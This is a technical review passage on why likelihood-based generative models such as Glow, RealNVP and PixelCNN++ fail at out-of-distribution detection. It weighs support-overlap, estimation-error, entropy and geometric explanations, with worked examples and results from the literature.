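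Li and colleagues found a similar conflict with real data. They fitted a Gaussian cluster to each ImageNet class, using features from a ResNet-50 classifier. As they moved the model's covariance matrix towards the identity matrix, the fit got worse but OOD detection steadily improved. Among RealNVP flows of different sizes trained on CelebA, those with better likelihoods were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. But all of these models are imperfect, so we can't tell from the comparisons how well the true density would have done.

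To compare a trained model with the true density, Zhang and colleagues needed a distribution whose density they could compute. They used an existing Glow model, trained on CIFAR-10, as the true distribution P. They drew 40,000 images from it, trained a smaller Glow on them for only 50 epochs, and used CelebA faces as the OOD data. The supports overlap because the original Glow gives every face a positive density. On new samples from P, the original Glow averaged 3.45 bits per dimension and the smaller one 3.67, which is worse by about 676 bits per image. Yet the AUROC rose from 0.96 with the original Glow to 0.98 with the smaller one. The smaller Glow gave lower densities to both kinds of image, but the drop was larger for the faces.

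The experiment confirms that the effect can occur in a deep network. But it covers only one pair of distributions, which the true model already separated well, so it provides little evidence about how common or how large the effect is.

It is also unclear why someone who believes the supports overlap should find the wrong-model result implausible. On the true-density explanation, house numbers have a higher true density than ordinary photographs, so the true density ranks them wrongly, and any model that underrated house numbers would be a better detector. The result follows from that position and therefore cannot refute it. It does show why the choice between the explanations matters. If the supports are disjoint, a perfect model has an AUROC of 1 and better density models could in principle solve the problem, but if they overlap, a better model may make detection worse.

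### The case for disjoint supports

Zhang and colleagues reject overlap because of the two consequences and because they consider the typical set an arbitrary boundary. The consequences are less strange than Zhang and colleagues suggest, so their case depends more on a direct appeal to intuition. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the true CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many samples, but concede that this assumption is "untestable".

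Whether a picture that shows only a house number lies inside the support of the distribution behind CIFAR-10 depends partly on how that distribution is defined. If it is an idealized source of animal and vehicle pictures, such a picture is impossible by definition. If it is the actual process by which people collected and labelled the images, the picture may have a tiny positive probability, because people occasionally made mistakes.

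The estimation-error explanation doesn't require disjoint supports. It only requires the model's density for house numbers to be far above the true density, so a true density near zero works almost as well as zero. The error would then lie inside the support, as in the claim in circulation. Zhang and colleagues don't defend this version, but their account of how models go wrong doesn't exclude it.

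Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, favour a different explanation but accept part of this one. They note that if the supports are disjoint, a perfect model would give OOD images an average log-likelihood of minus infinity. Real models don't, which suggests to them that model fit "may indeed be part of the issue". This is a limited concession, because a flow gives every image a positive density by design. A flow that gave house numbers a very small density would also be wrong by this standard, but they would still be easy to detect. An explanation must also account for house numbers getting a higher density than the photographs.

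Later papers sometimes misreport the 2021 conclusion. Bomatter and colleagues correctly describe it as challenging the typical set hypothesis and attributing the paradox to estimation error. *Resultant* (2024), a paper on unsupervised OOD detection, overstates it by saying that some researchers "proved" the hypothesis incorrect, since the argument rests on an assumption that nobody can test. Kim and Yoon cite Zhang and colleagues for the finding that the paradox can arise even with a perfect density model, but Zhang and colleagues showed this only for overlapping supports, which they consider implausible for these datasets.

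### How a small leak reverses the ranking

Zhang and colleagues use a counting example to explain how a model could wrongly give house numbers high density yet never generate one. Let P be uniform on a million items, so that each has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and let Q be uniform on 10,000 other items. Suppose a model of P wrongly moves 1% of the probability from P's items to Q's and spreads it evenly. Each Q item now has a probability of 0.01/10,000 = 10⁻⁶, and each P item has 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. The model therefore gives every Q item a higher probability than every P item, and the AUROC falls from 1 to 0. The average log-likelihood of P's items drops by only 0.01 nats, from −13.816 to −13.826.

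In general, a leak of size ε reverses the ranking if

ε > |Q| / (|P| + |Q|)

where |P| and |Q| are the numbers of items in the two supports. The smaller Q's support is, the smaller the leak can be. With 100 items in Q, a leak of about 0.01% is enough, and it costs about 0.0001 nats.

A 1% leak would still be noticeable, because one in every hundred generated samples would be a Q item. With images the leak can be far smaller. Glow's density for a typical SVHN image was about 2³³⁰⁰ times that for a typical CIFAR-10 image. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model spreads its density evenly over a region of photographs and a separate region of house numbers. If the house numbers hold one billionth of the mass, their region must be smaller by a factor of about 2³³³⁰. In 3,072 dimensions, a region 0.47 times as wide in every direction is small enough. A house number would turn up once in a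 billion samples, and the leak would lower the model's average log-likelihood by a billionth of a nat per image, so neither inspecting samples nor measuring held-out likelihood would reveal it.

The example also fits the direction of the effect. If P has the smaller support, with 10,000 items against a million for Q, the model must leak 99% of its mass to Q before it assigns Q's items higher probability than P's. Such a model would rarely generate anything from P. This matches the finding that a Glow trained on SVHN did not assign higher densities to CIFAR-10.

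Zhang and colleagues give a reason to think that SVHN has a smaller support than CIFAR-10, though this is hard to establish. There are many more ways to arrange pixels into a textured pattern than into a smooth one. The first pixel of a solid-colour image determines all the others, so there are only 256³, or about 17 million, such images, whereas there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images of random noise. Images of house numbers are mostly smooth, so they may occupy much less volume than photographs of animals and vehicles.

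Because the OOD region has a small volume, overestimating its density has little effect on the model's overall fit, but that doesn't explain why the model makes this error. The misplaced probability mass could go to any of countless small regions, most of which contain nothing recognizable. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the combination of architecture and training objective is responsible. They also acknowledge that the misplaced mass may not be negligible, particularly if a model assigns too much density to several OOD distributions at once.

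### The geometric version and its objection

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, agree that CIFAR-10 and SVHN probably have no images in common, and they work out what the leak looks like in a continuous space. They illustrate it with a three-dimensional model that has two clusters. For example, the main cluster could be a thin sheet, 1 wide in two directions and 0.0001 in the third, that holds 99.9% of the mass. The other could be a thread, 1 wide in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two, that holds 0.1%. The thread's volume would be 10,000 times smaller than the sheet's, so the density at its centre would be about ten times that at the centre of the sheet.

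On this account, simple images resemble the thread because they can vary in fewer directions. Kamkari and colleagues estimate this number, the local intrinsic dimension, from the trained model. Their detector accepts an image only if both its density and its local dimension are high. With flows, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.063 with likelihood alone to 0.936, and for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST from 0.073 to 0.951. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, it rose from 0.391 to only 0.655. These results support the idea that the models put little mass at high density around simple images, but they don't rule out that the true distribution does the same.

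However, Kamkari and colleagues call the emphasis on poor fit "inconsistent" with their results. They repeated the tests with images generated by the flow in place of real ID images, which makes the flow a perfect model of the ID data. The reversal remained, with likelihood AUROCs of 0.014 for generated CIFAR-10 images against SVHN, 0.239 for the same images against CelebA, and 0.000 for generated Fashion-MNIST images against MNIST.

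The results show that a perfect model of some distribution can have the reversal, but that distribution is the flow's own and includes whatever errors the flow made when it learned from real photographs. In the counting example, someone could likewise declare the leaky model to be the true distribution. It would then be a perfect model of itself that ranks every Q item above every P item, but the leak would still be an error about P.

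Kamkari and colleagues' experiments also provide direct evidence of poor fit. A flow trained on MNIST assigned higher likelihoods to real digits than to clothing images almost without exception (AUROC 1.000). When generated digits replaced the real ones, the AUROC was 0.007. A flow that matched the true distribution of digits would give real and generated digits similar densities, so the two AUROCs would be close. A diffusion model trained on MNIST had the same problem, with AUROCs of 0.996 and 0.000.

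The CelebA figure of 0.239 is far below the 0.96 in the Glow experiment, even though both treat a flow trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution. Kamkari and colleagues used a different kind of flow and a cropped version of CelebA. Either change could explain the gap, and results for faces evidently depend on such details.

### Correcting the error

Zhang and colleagues reinterpret typicality tests as corrections for a known model error. If a model wrongly gives OOD images higher likelihoods than training images, the OOD likelihoods will be further from the training average than the likelihoods of ID test images. A test that measures this distance will outperform a plain density threshold, whether or not the OOD images lie inside the support. A natural refinement of this test is a simplified form of DoSE that uses only the likelihood. Because these tests correct for one particular error,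 Zhang and colleagues don't expect them to help against every OOD distribution.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath would prefer to improve the models, and they see two places to intervene, one of which is the architecture. They cite Schirrmeister and colleagues, who found that replacing Glow's convolutional layers with fully connected ones improved OOD detection on the problematic pairs but gave worse likelihoods. Convolutional layers suit images in general, which may be why models that use them assign high likelihoods to unrelated images.

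The other source of error is the training objective. Maximum likelihood training heavily penalizes a model that gives almost no density to real training images, but barely penalizes one that puts a little mass outside the support. With limited data, it therefore favours distributions that are too spread out. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, make a related point by constructing a density that equals a given density *p* on all the training images but is also high on a chosen set of OOD images. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so the objective does not favour the one that detects OOD images.

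This kind of error is probably systematic rather than caused by the particular images in the training set. In the 2018 experiments, averaging five Glow models left the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN almost unchanged. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* describes a newer density model whose estimated log-probabilities do not depend on the specific training images. Collecting more images from the same source is unlikely to remove any errors that remain in such a model.

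To find out whether existing architectures could do better, Zhang and colleagues changed the objective for PixelCNN++. The new version rewards high likelihood on Fashion-MNIST images and, at the same time, low likelihood on MNIST images. They trained five models with each objective and averaged the results:

| Training objective | Log-likelihood on Fashion-MNIST | AUROC against MNIST |
|---|---|---|
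| Maximum likelihood | −1550 | 0.097 |
| Maximum likelihood, with MNIST pushed down | −1562 | 1.000 |

Detection went from far below chance to perfect, while the log-likelihood on Fashion-MNIST fell by less than 1%. PixelCNN++ can therefore represent a density that fits clothing well and is low on digits, but ordinary training doesn't find it. Kirichenko and colleagues had run the same kind of experiment with RealNVP flows, raising the likelihood of CIFAR-10 while lowering that of SVHN or CelebA, and the reverse.

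The experiment is much less impressive as a test of a detector, because the models trained on the same OOD dataset that they had to detect. A detector that protects a classifier has to handle inputs that nobody anticipated. Hendrycks and colleagues had run a harder test, in which they trained PixelCNN++ against one collection of outliers and evaluated it on other datasets.

The PixelCNN++ result also fits the true-density explanation. If digits had high density but very little mass under the true Fashion-MNIST distribution, a model could assign them lower density and still fit clothing images almost as well. The experiment shows that a model can fit clothing images well without assigning high density to digits, but it doesn't show whether a model that does assign them high density is wrong.

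## The view that density is the wrong measure even for a perfect model

Bayes' rule makes the wrong-measure explanation precise. Let *p*(*x*) be an input's density under P and *q*(*x*) its density under the OOD source. Then

odds that *x* is OOD = (OOD share of inputs / ID share of inputs) × *q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)

A generative model trained on P estimates only *p*(*x*). Li and colleagues conclude that density is the wrong quantity to threshold, however well the model fits. On this view, neither support overlap nor estimation error is the root of the problem.

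A density threshold works if *q*(*x*) is the same for every input, because the odds then depend only on *p*(*x*). Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, note that thresholding a density in effect compares P with a uniform distribution over all inputs. Almost every image drawn from a uniform distribution looks like random noise. This is consistent with the earlier result for PixelCNN++, whose likelihoods separated CIFAR-10 perfectly from noise but were higher for SVHN than for CIFAR-10.

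### The two-Gaussian example

In Li and colleagues' example, ID and OOD inputs come from Gaussians with variance 1 and means of 0 and 2, respectively. A short calculation shows that the true density achieves an AUROC of 0.855, while the maximum is 0.921.

The true density ranks inputs by their distance from 0. An ID draw *X* therefore beats an OOD draw *Y* if *X*² < *Y*², which is the same as (*Y* − *X*)(*Y* + *X*) > 0. The two factors are independent Gaussians with mean 2 and variance 2, so each is positive with probability 0.921. The product is positive if both factors are positive or both are negative, which gives

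AUROC = 0.921² + 0.079² = 0.855

The best detector uses the ratio *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) = exp(2 − 2*x*), which falls as *x* grows. It ranks a pair correctly whenever *Y* > *X*, so its AUROC is P(*Y* > *X*) = 0.921.

The true density performs worse because it gives x and −x the same score. For example, −1.5 is 148 times as likely under P as under Q, but 1.5 is 2.7 times as likely under Q as under P. A model whose mean lies far to the left ranks inputs almost entirely by how far left they are, as the best detector does.

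How well a model fits P can be a poor guide to how well it detects OOD inputs here. Models with means of −0.5 and 0.5 are equally far from P, but their AUROCs are 0.907 and 0.719. Nobody could use this difference to improve detection without knowing where the OOD inputs are, because a model with mean −1 does better than the true density when the OOD inputs have mean 2 but no better than guessing when they have mean −2.

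Zhang and colleagues had also derived the consequence that a wrong model can outperform the true one, and counted it as a reason to reject support overlap. Li and colleagues accept it as a fact about density. Zhang and colleagues' argument only works on readers who find the consequence implausible, and the example makes it look ordinary because it needs only one dimension and two bell curves, with no neural network.

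However, the two Gaussians overlap everywhere. Li and colleagues write that knowing *p*(*x*) generally gives no information about the ratio of the two densities, but disjoint supports are an exception. Where *p*(*x*) is zero, the odds that *x* is OOD are infinite for any positive OOD density *q*(*x*).

In Li and colleagues' experiments on real data, too, models that fit better were sometimes worse at detection. Gaussian clusters, the model behind the Mahalanobis distance, detected OOD images better as their fit got worse. The OOD test images came from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs whose classes do not occur in the training set. The pattern was less regular for RealNVP flows trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10. The flows with the worst likelihoods detected poorly, and as the likelihoods improved, AUROC rose at first but eventually fell.

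A good density model may also capture distinctions that don't matter to the user. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that captures breed frequencies perfectly will rate every dog as more anomalous than any cat. A user who wants to detect other animals needs a model of the coarser categories, cat and dog. Typicality has a similar problem. The centre of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is highly atypical by its distance from the origin, but the average of its coordinates is 0, the expected value for a random draw. The point with every coordinate equal to 1 is at the typical distance from the origin, but its average is about 55 standard deviations from the expected value.

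### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh build their argument on the fact that density depends on how volume is measured. If an invertible function *f* gives each input a new description, the density changes to

new density = old density / |det ∂*f*/∂*x*|

Density falls where *f* pushes inputs apart and rises where *f* squeezes them together, although the inputs and their probabilities stay the same.

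The earlier number-line distribution, with 1% of its mass on a sliver of density 10 and the rest on a longer interval of density 0.99, shows how this can reverse a ranking. Stretching the sliver by a factor of 1,000, and shifting everything to its right to make room, makes it one unit wide and lowers its density to 0.01. The density of the longer interval remains 0.99. Under a density threshold, points in the sliver therefore go from the most trusted to the least trusted.

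Le Lan and Dinh propose as a principle that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector's verdict should not depend on such a choice. They then prove how badly density violates it. If P has positive density throughout a convex region, which means a region without gaps or dents, the following constructions are possible:

- One change of coordinates turns P into a uniform distribution. Every input then has the same density, so a density threshold cannot rank them and the typicality test accepts them all.
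- For any continuous score with a positive lower bound, some change of coordinates makes the new density equal to that score. It only has to alter one coordinate of each input.
- In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was.

The last construction also affects tests in a flow's noise space. Two flows could both map P perfectly onto a standard Gaussian, but one could place an odd image on the shell while the other places the same image near the centre.

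Zhang and colleagues reply that a point outside the support of P stays outside it under any invertible change of coordinates. Its density remains zero, so it cannot rank above a point inside the support. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise to either dataset would give every possible image a positive density, and that intuitions about high-dimensional data are a poor basis for assuming that the supports are disjoint.

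The reply is sound for disjoint supports, and the answer about noise is weaker than it seems. Suppose P consists of CIFAR-10 photographs with noise of one brightness level added to each value, and a house number differs from every photograph by at least ten levels per value. The supports now overlap, but the house number's log-density is about 150,000 nats lower than an ordinary photograph's. A change of coordinates could still reverse the ranking, but it would have to distort volumes by a factor of about e¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰.

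Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, measured how an everyday change of coordinates affects density. Converting 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and brightness changed their densities by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension. The difference between those extremes is larger than Glow's gap of about 1.07 between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so the choice of colour system can determine whether a detector flags a particular image. But the figures cover only CIFAR-10 images and don't show that the density ranking of the two datasets would reverse. Even 1.76 bits per dimension is only about 3,700 nats per image, a small fraction of what the noise example would require.

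The formula is also limited to densities, whereas digital images are discrete, and renaming the possible images does not change the probability of any of them. PixelCNN++ assigns probabilities to discrete images and shows the same reversal as Glow, so the change-of-coordinates formula cannot be the whole explanation. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction doesn't apply directly to discrete data, but point out that the choice of how finely to divide the inputs affects the probabilities in a similar way.

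Dauncey and colleagues also found a score that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. The volume factor doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so it disappears from the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to those parameters. This may explain why likelihood works well as a training objective while its value is a poor OOD score. Their detector measures the size of this gradient in each layer of the network and outperformed the typicality test for most combinations of model and dataset.

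### Flows and local pixel patterns

The coordinate argument shows that density can mislead, but not why it favours house numbers in particular. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* looks for the reason inside the flow. RealNVP and Glow are made of coupling layers, each of which keeps part of the image fixed and changes the rest:

new value = (old value + *t*) × exp(*s*)

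A neural network computes *t* and *s* from the fixed part. The layer adds its values of *s* to the log-density, so training favors large ones. But a large *s* also magnifies the sum of *t* and the old value, and a large result lies far out in the Gaussian, where density is low. A large *s* therefore gives a high density only where *t* nearly cancels the old value, which requires the network to predict that value well from the fixed part.

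A flow thus gives a high density to any image whose pixels are easy to predict from other pixels. Halving the typical prediction error raises the log-density by roughly one bit per dimension, so errors about half as large on SVHN as on CIFAR-10 would account for the whole gap of 1.075 bits per dimension.

Kirichenko and colleagues found two ways in which flows predict images unlike their training data. In the usual checkerboard arrangement, every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so a flow trained only on clothing could fill in handwritten digits. When they hid the top or bottom half instead, the first layer predicted badly, but later layers reconstructed the hidden half of a digit almost perfectly. The earlier layer had encoded information about one half in the other, and the next layer decoded it.

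To test the explanation, they put a narrow bottleneck into the prediction networks so that these could no longer pass on fine detail. The flow trained on Fashion-MNIST then gave digits lower likelihoods than clothing, while the likelihood of clothing stayed the same. The bottleneck also helped a flow trained on CelebA, although SVHN still scored slightly higher than the faces. In another test, they trained flows on features from EfficientNet, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, instead of on pixels:

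| ID dataset | OOD dataset | AUROC on pixels | AUROC on EfficientNet features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |

The bottleneck result supports the estimation-error explanation better than the experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ to assign digits low density, because the flow in the bottleneck experiment was not trained on digits at all. Two flows fit the clothing data about equally well, but only one assigns digits higher density than clothing, so the reversal depends on the architecture as well as the data. The flow with the reversal may still be closer to the true density of digits. The feature results support the view that density is only as good as the representation, but EfficientNet discards information about the image, so using its features is more than a change of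 coordinates.

Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet. Their score was the diffusion loss, which measures how badly the model removes noise from an image. The loss did reasonably well at detecting photographs from iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal species, as out-of-distribution, but failed completely on close-ups of textures. The model often restored noisy texture images accurately although it had never trained on them. A low loss therefore meant that an image was easy to restore, not that it resembled the training images. The loss only approximates a bound on the likelihood, so the experiment doesn't show how the exact density would behave.

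### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem locate the problem in the data. They split the average log-likelihood that a model with density *m* gives to inputs from Q into two terms:

average of log *m*(*x*) over Q = −KL(Q, *m*) − H(Q)

KL(Q, *m*) measures how far the model is from Q, and H(Q) is the entropy of Q. The same formula holds for P, and a perfect model of P has KL(P, *m*) = 0. House numbers will then get the higher average if

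H(P) > H(Q) + KL(Q, *m*)

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue that even a perfect model of CIFAR-10 could assign higher likelihoods on average to house numbers, because CIFAR-10 photographs are more varied and presumably have much higher entropy. They also show that the same reversal would hold for most individual images if the gap between the average log-likelihoods is large compared with their spread. If the gap is five times the standard deviation of the difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score, the OOD score is higher in at least 96% of pairs.

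The formula is correct, but it doesn't establish that low entropy causes high likelihood, because the KL term also depends on the entropy of Q. Suppose that P is uniform on 1,000 images and Q is uniform on 10 of them. The entropy of Q is lower by 4.6 nats, but KL(Q, *m*) for a perfect model of P is 4.6 nats, so the two cancel and both sources get an average log-likelihood of −6.9. The reversal occurs only if P already puts more density on Q's images than on its own typical ones, which is what needs explaining. The argument also assumes that P and Q have the same support. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments, and they note that entropy is difficult to estimate in high dimensions.

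In February 2026, Kim and Yoon tested the explanation by raising the entropy of the OOD data. They added Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scored them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA. As the noise grew, the AUROC rose from far below chance to nearly 1. They also proved a lower bound on the gap between the average log-likelihoods of ID and noisy OOD inputs:

gap ≥ (*d*/2) log(exp(2H(Q)/*d*) + 2π*e*σ²) − H(P) − KL(P, *m*)

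where *d* is the number of values in an image and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The bound rises with σ, so enough noise guarantees the correct order on average.

A real detector doesn't know which inputs to add noise to. Kim and Yoon's method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), decides with the help of a second network:

1. Pass the ID images through a pretrained feature extractor and store the features.
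2. Find the stored image whose features are most similar to those of the new input.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the new input, with more noise the lower the similarity.
4. Flag the input if the flow gives the noisy version a low likelihood.

SPEM restored the expected order across ten pairs of datasets, but a variant that gave the flow only the noise, without the image, worked about as well. Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy affects the likelihood ranking more than image content does. The variant also shows that the pretrained extractor is what detects out-of-distribution inputs, since the flow only measures how much noise it received, and the similarity score had already set that amount.

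These results also fit explanations other than entropy. Noise makes pixels harder to predict from their neighbours, so the local-pattern explanation also implies that noisy house numbers should lose their high density. Zhang and colleagues could accept the results too, since a model may overestimate the density of clean house numbers and still give noisy ones a low density.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem recommend subtracting the log-density of a reference model, such as one trained on a broad collection of images, or using the file size from a compressor like PNG as a stand-in. Both log-densities are averaged over the same inputs, so H(Q) cancels. Le Lan and Dinh also favour such ratios, because the volume factor from a change of coordinates cancels too. In Bayes' rule, the reference model takes the place of the missing *q*(*x*). However, a poorly chosen reference model will miss OOD inputs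 that it does not cover. Dauncey and colleagues add that some methods reintroduce a dependence on the coordinates, for example by creating reference data from uniformly random pixels.

### Small volumes around simple images

In Kamkari and colleagues' geometric account, simple images occupy tiny volumes. This also explains why the reversal occurs only when the OOD images are simpler than the training images.

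Dauncey and colleagues calculated that, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, all MNIST images fit into a region with a volume of about 10⁻¹¹⁶. A model that put only a trillionth of its mass there would give the region an average density of 10¹⁰⁴. This is too low to explain the reversal, because the 2018 Glow model's average of 2.958 bits per dimension on Fashion-MNIST corresponds to a density of about 10¹¹⁹⁰ on the same scale. Therefore, either the digits must occupy a much smaller volume, or the model must concentrate its mass in a small part of the region.

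Kamkari and colleagues consider the detection problem ill-posed unless ID and OOD images lie on separate surfaces, so they expect the true density to be close to zero at OOD images. That makes their account hard to distinguish from the estimation-error explanation, although they object to blaming poor fit. They propose checking the local dimension (the number of directions in which similar images vary) as well as the density. Unlike a better density model, this check adds information that density lacks. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates can alter the density at an image but not the local dimension.

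### Tabular data

Evidence from tables of measurements suggests that density usually works as a measure of familiarity on such data, which counts against the view that it is a poor measure everywhere. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on one class from each of two physics datasets and tried to detect the other class, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.88. Those scores are far from perfect, but the unseen class did not tend to get higher density than the training class.

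Kim, Phee and Yoon ran a much larger test in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (February 2026). They trained a simple flow on half of the normal examples in each of 47 tabular datasets and compared its likelihood with 13 other detectors. The flow had the highest average AUROC (0.858, against 0.836 for the runner-up) and ranked in the top two on 40% of the datasets.

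Kim and colleagues' claim that the reversal is rare relies on a relative definition. A dataset counts as a reversal only if most of the other detectors beat the flow and even the smallest of their winning margins is substantial. This is very lenient toward the flow, because a single detector that barely beats the flow is enough to exclude a dataset. On the yeast dataset, the flow's AUROC was below 0.5, but the dataset did not count because the smallest margin was 0.0002. Kim and colleagues defend this by arguing that the data were probably hard for every detector, since most of the others also scored below 0.5. The flow's high average AUROC is stronger evidence and does not depend on the definition.

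Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to two properties of tabular data. Most of the datasets have fewer than 100 columns, compared with 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and the columns are less strongly correlated than neighbouring pixels. The weaker correlation fits the local-pattern explanation, because there are fewer generic regularities for a flow to learn. The smaller number of dimensions fits the two main rival explanations. It fits the true-density explanation because density and mass diverge less in few dimensions, and the estimation-error explanation because the true density is easier to estimate.

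The results are harder to reconcile with a strong reading of the coordinate argument, which applies even in one dimension. A table's columns can in principle give a misleading density, but people usually choose columns because they measure something relevant, whereas a single pixel carries almost no information about what an image shows.

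## How much error overlapping distributions force on a detector

Zhang and colleagues argue that if CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlapped, no detector could separate them perfectly. That is true if the two distributions share mass, but the unavoidable error can range from almost nothing to 50%, depending on how much they share.

### The smallest possible error

Suppose half of all inputs come from P and half from Q, and a detector flags every input in some region A. It makes a mistake when an ID input falls inside A or an OOD input falls outside it, so

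error = ½ P(A) + ½ (1 − Q(A)) = ½ − ½ (Q(A) − P(A))

The error is smallest when A contains exactly the inputs that are likelier under Q than under P. The difference Q(A) − P(A) then reaches its maximum, which statisticians call the total variation distance (TV). It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no mass in common. This gives

smallest error = (1 − TV) / 2

The shared mass, 1 − TV, is the area under both density curves. The smallest error a detector can achieve, even with perfect knowledge of P and Q, is half this area.

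For ID inputs from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with variance 1, the curves cross at 1. The best detector flags everything above 1. It wrongly flags 15.9% of ID inputs and misses 15.9% of OOD inputs, so its error is 15.9%. Other pairs of distributions give very different figures:

| ID source | OOD source | Where both can produce inputs | Shared mass | Smallest error |
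|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean 0 | Gaussian, mean 0.2 | Everywhere | 92.0% | 46.0% |
| Gaussian, mean 0 | Gaussian, mean 2 | Everywhere | 31.7% | 15.9% |
| Gaussian, mean 0 | Gaussian, mean 6 | Everywhere | 0.27% | 0.13% |
| Die with faces 1 to 6 | Die with faces 5 to 10 | Only at 5 and 6 | 33.3% | 16.7% |

All three Gaussian pairs have the same support, the whole number line, yet the smallest possible error ranges from 46% to nearly zero. We can therefore infer very little about how well a detector can do from the fact that two supports overlap.

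A detector can also fail badly when the shared mass is small. The earlier number-line distribution has 1% of its mass on a dense sliver between 0 and 0.001. If OOD inputs are spread evenly over that sliver, the shared mass is 1%, and a detector that flags the sliver has an error of 0.5%. A detector that flags low densities has an error of at least 50%, because the sliver is the densest part of P. Overlap accounts for half a percentage point of that error, and the rest comes from using density as the score.

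Overlap between two distributions limits how far a detector's AUROC can rise above 0.5, but it cannot push the AUROC below 0.5. Kim and Yoon's flow had an AUROC of 0.026 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, so flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would give 0.974. Two distributions with shared mass *s* allow no AUROC above 1 − *s*²/2, so CIFAR-10 and SVHN share at most about 23% of their mass, and the smallest possible error is at most about 11%. The shared mass may well be zero. Any overlap that does exist is not the reason the likelihood ranks the two datasets in the wrong order.

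### Learning from ID data alone

The formula describes a detector that knows both distributions, but real detectors usually learn from ID data alone. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when ID data is enough. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, gets as close as desired to the lowest error its class of models can achieve. The algorithm must do this for every pair of distributions under consideration and, because the share of OOD inputs isn't known in advance, for every possible share.

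In their definition, P and Q overlap if both densities are positive on a region that is large enough to matter, which amounts to having some shared mass. They prove that detection is not learnable if any pair under consideration overlaps and two further conditions hold:

- Some model in the class has an error of zero, or as close to zero as desired, on ID inputs alone.
- Some model in the class, not necessarily the same one, does equally well on OOD inputs alone.

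These conditions are often easy to meet. A model that never flags anything can be perfect on ID inputs if the classes are clear-cut, and a model that flags everything is perfect on OOD inputs. But no single model can be perfect on both, because it must either accept or flag the inputs in the shared region. The better choice depends on the share of inputs that are OOD, and ID data contain no information about that.

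For the Gaussians with means 0 and 2, the best threshold depends on the fraction of inputs that are OOD. It is 1 when half are OOD and about 3.3 when only 1% are. In the 1% case, a threshold of 3.3 gives an error of 0.95%, while a threshold of 1 gives 15.9%, nearly all of it false alarms. When half of the inputs are OOD, a threshold of 3.3 gives an error of 45%. Collecting more training data does not help choose the threshold, because the training data look the same in both cases.

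Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, even though AUROC does not depend on the OOD share. The difficulty for AUROC is that different OOD sources require different rankings of the inputs, as sources with means of 2 and −2 do.

In the theorem, "not learnable" means that no algorithm can guarantee an error close to the best possible one in every case, though an algorithm can still do well in many cases. The result also relies on the OOD share being unknown. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be learnable despite overlap if the share is known.

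Disjoint supports don't guarantee that an algorithm can learn an accurate detector either. Fang and colleagues showed this for classes of models with limited capacity, and Garov and Chaudhuri showed that it remains true with no restriction on the model. For example, suppose an OOD source always produces the same number between 0 and 1, and the ID source can produce any other number in that range. A detector that flags only the OOD number makes no errors, but no finite set of ID draws is enough to identify that number. If ID and OOD inputs are equally common, every algorithm has an expected error of at least 25% on some pair of distributions with disjoint supports, even though the smallest possible error for each pair is zero.

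Success therefore requires further assumptions, and Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of guarantee. Detection is uniformly learnable if a fixed number of training inputs, known in advance, is enough for a given accuracy on every pair of distributions under consideration. It is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always ends with an accurate detector, but the number of inputs it needs depends on the pair and has no common limit. Their results for continuous inputs are:

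| Assumption in addition to disjoint supports | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| The supports are more than a known distance apart | Yes | If the ID support has a known maximum width |
| The ID density or the OOD density is smooth, to a known degree | Yes | If the ID support has a known maximum width |
| The ID support is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
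| The ID support is convex and P has a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

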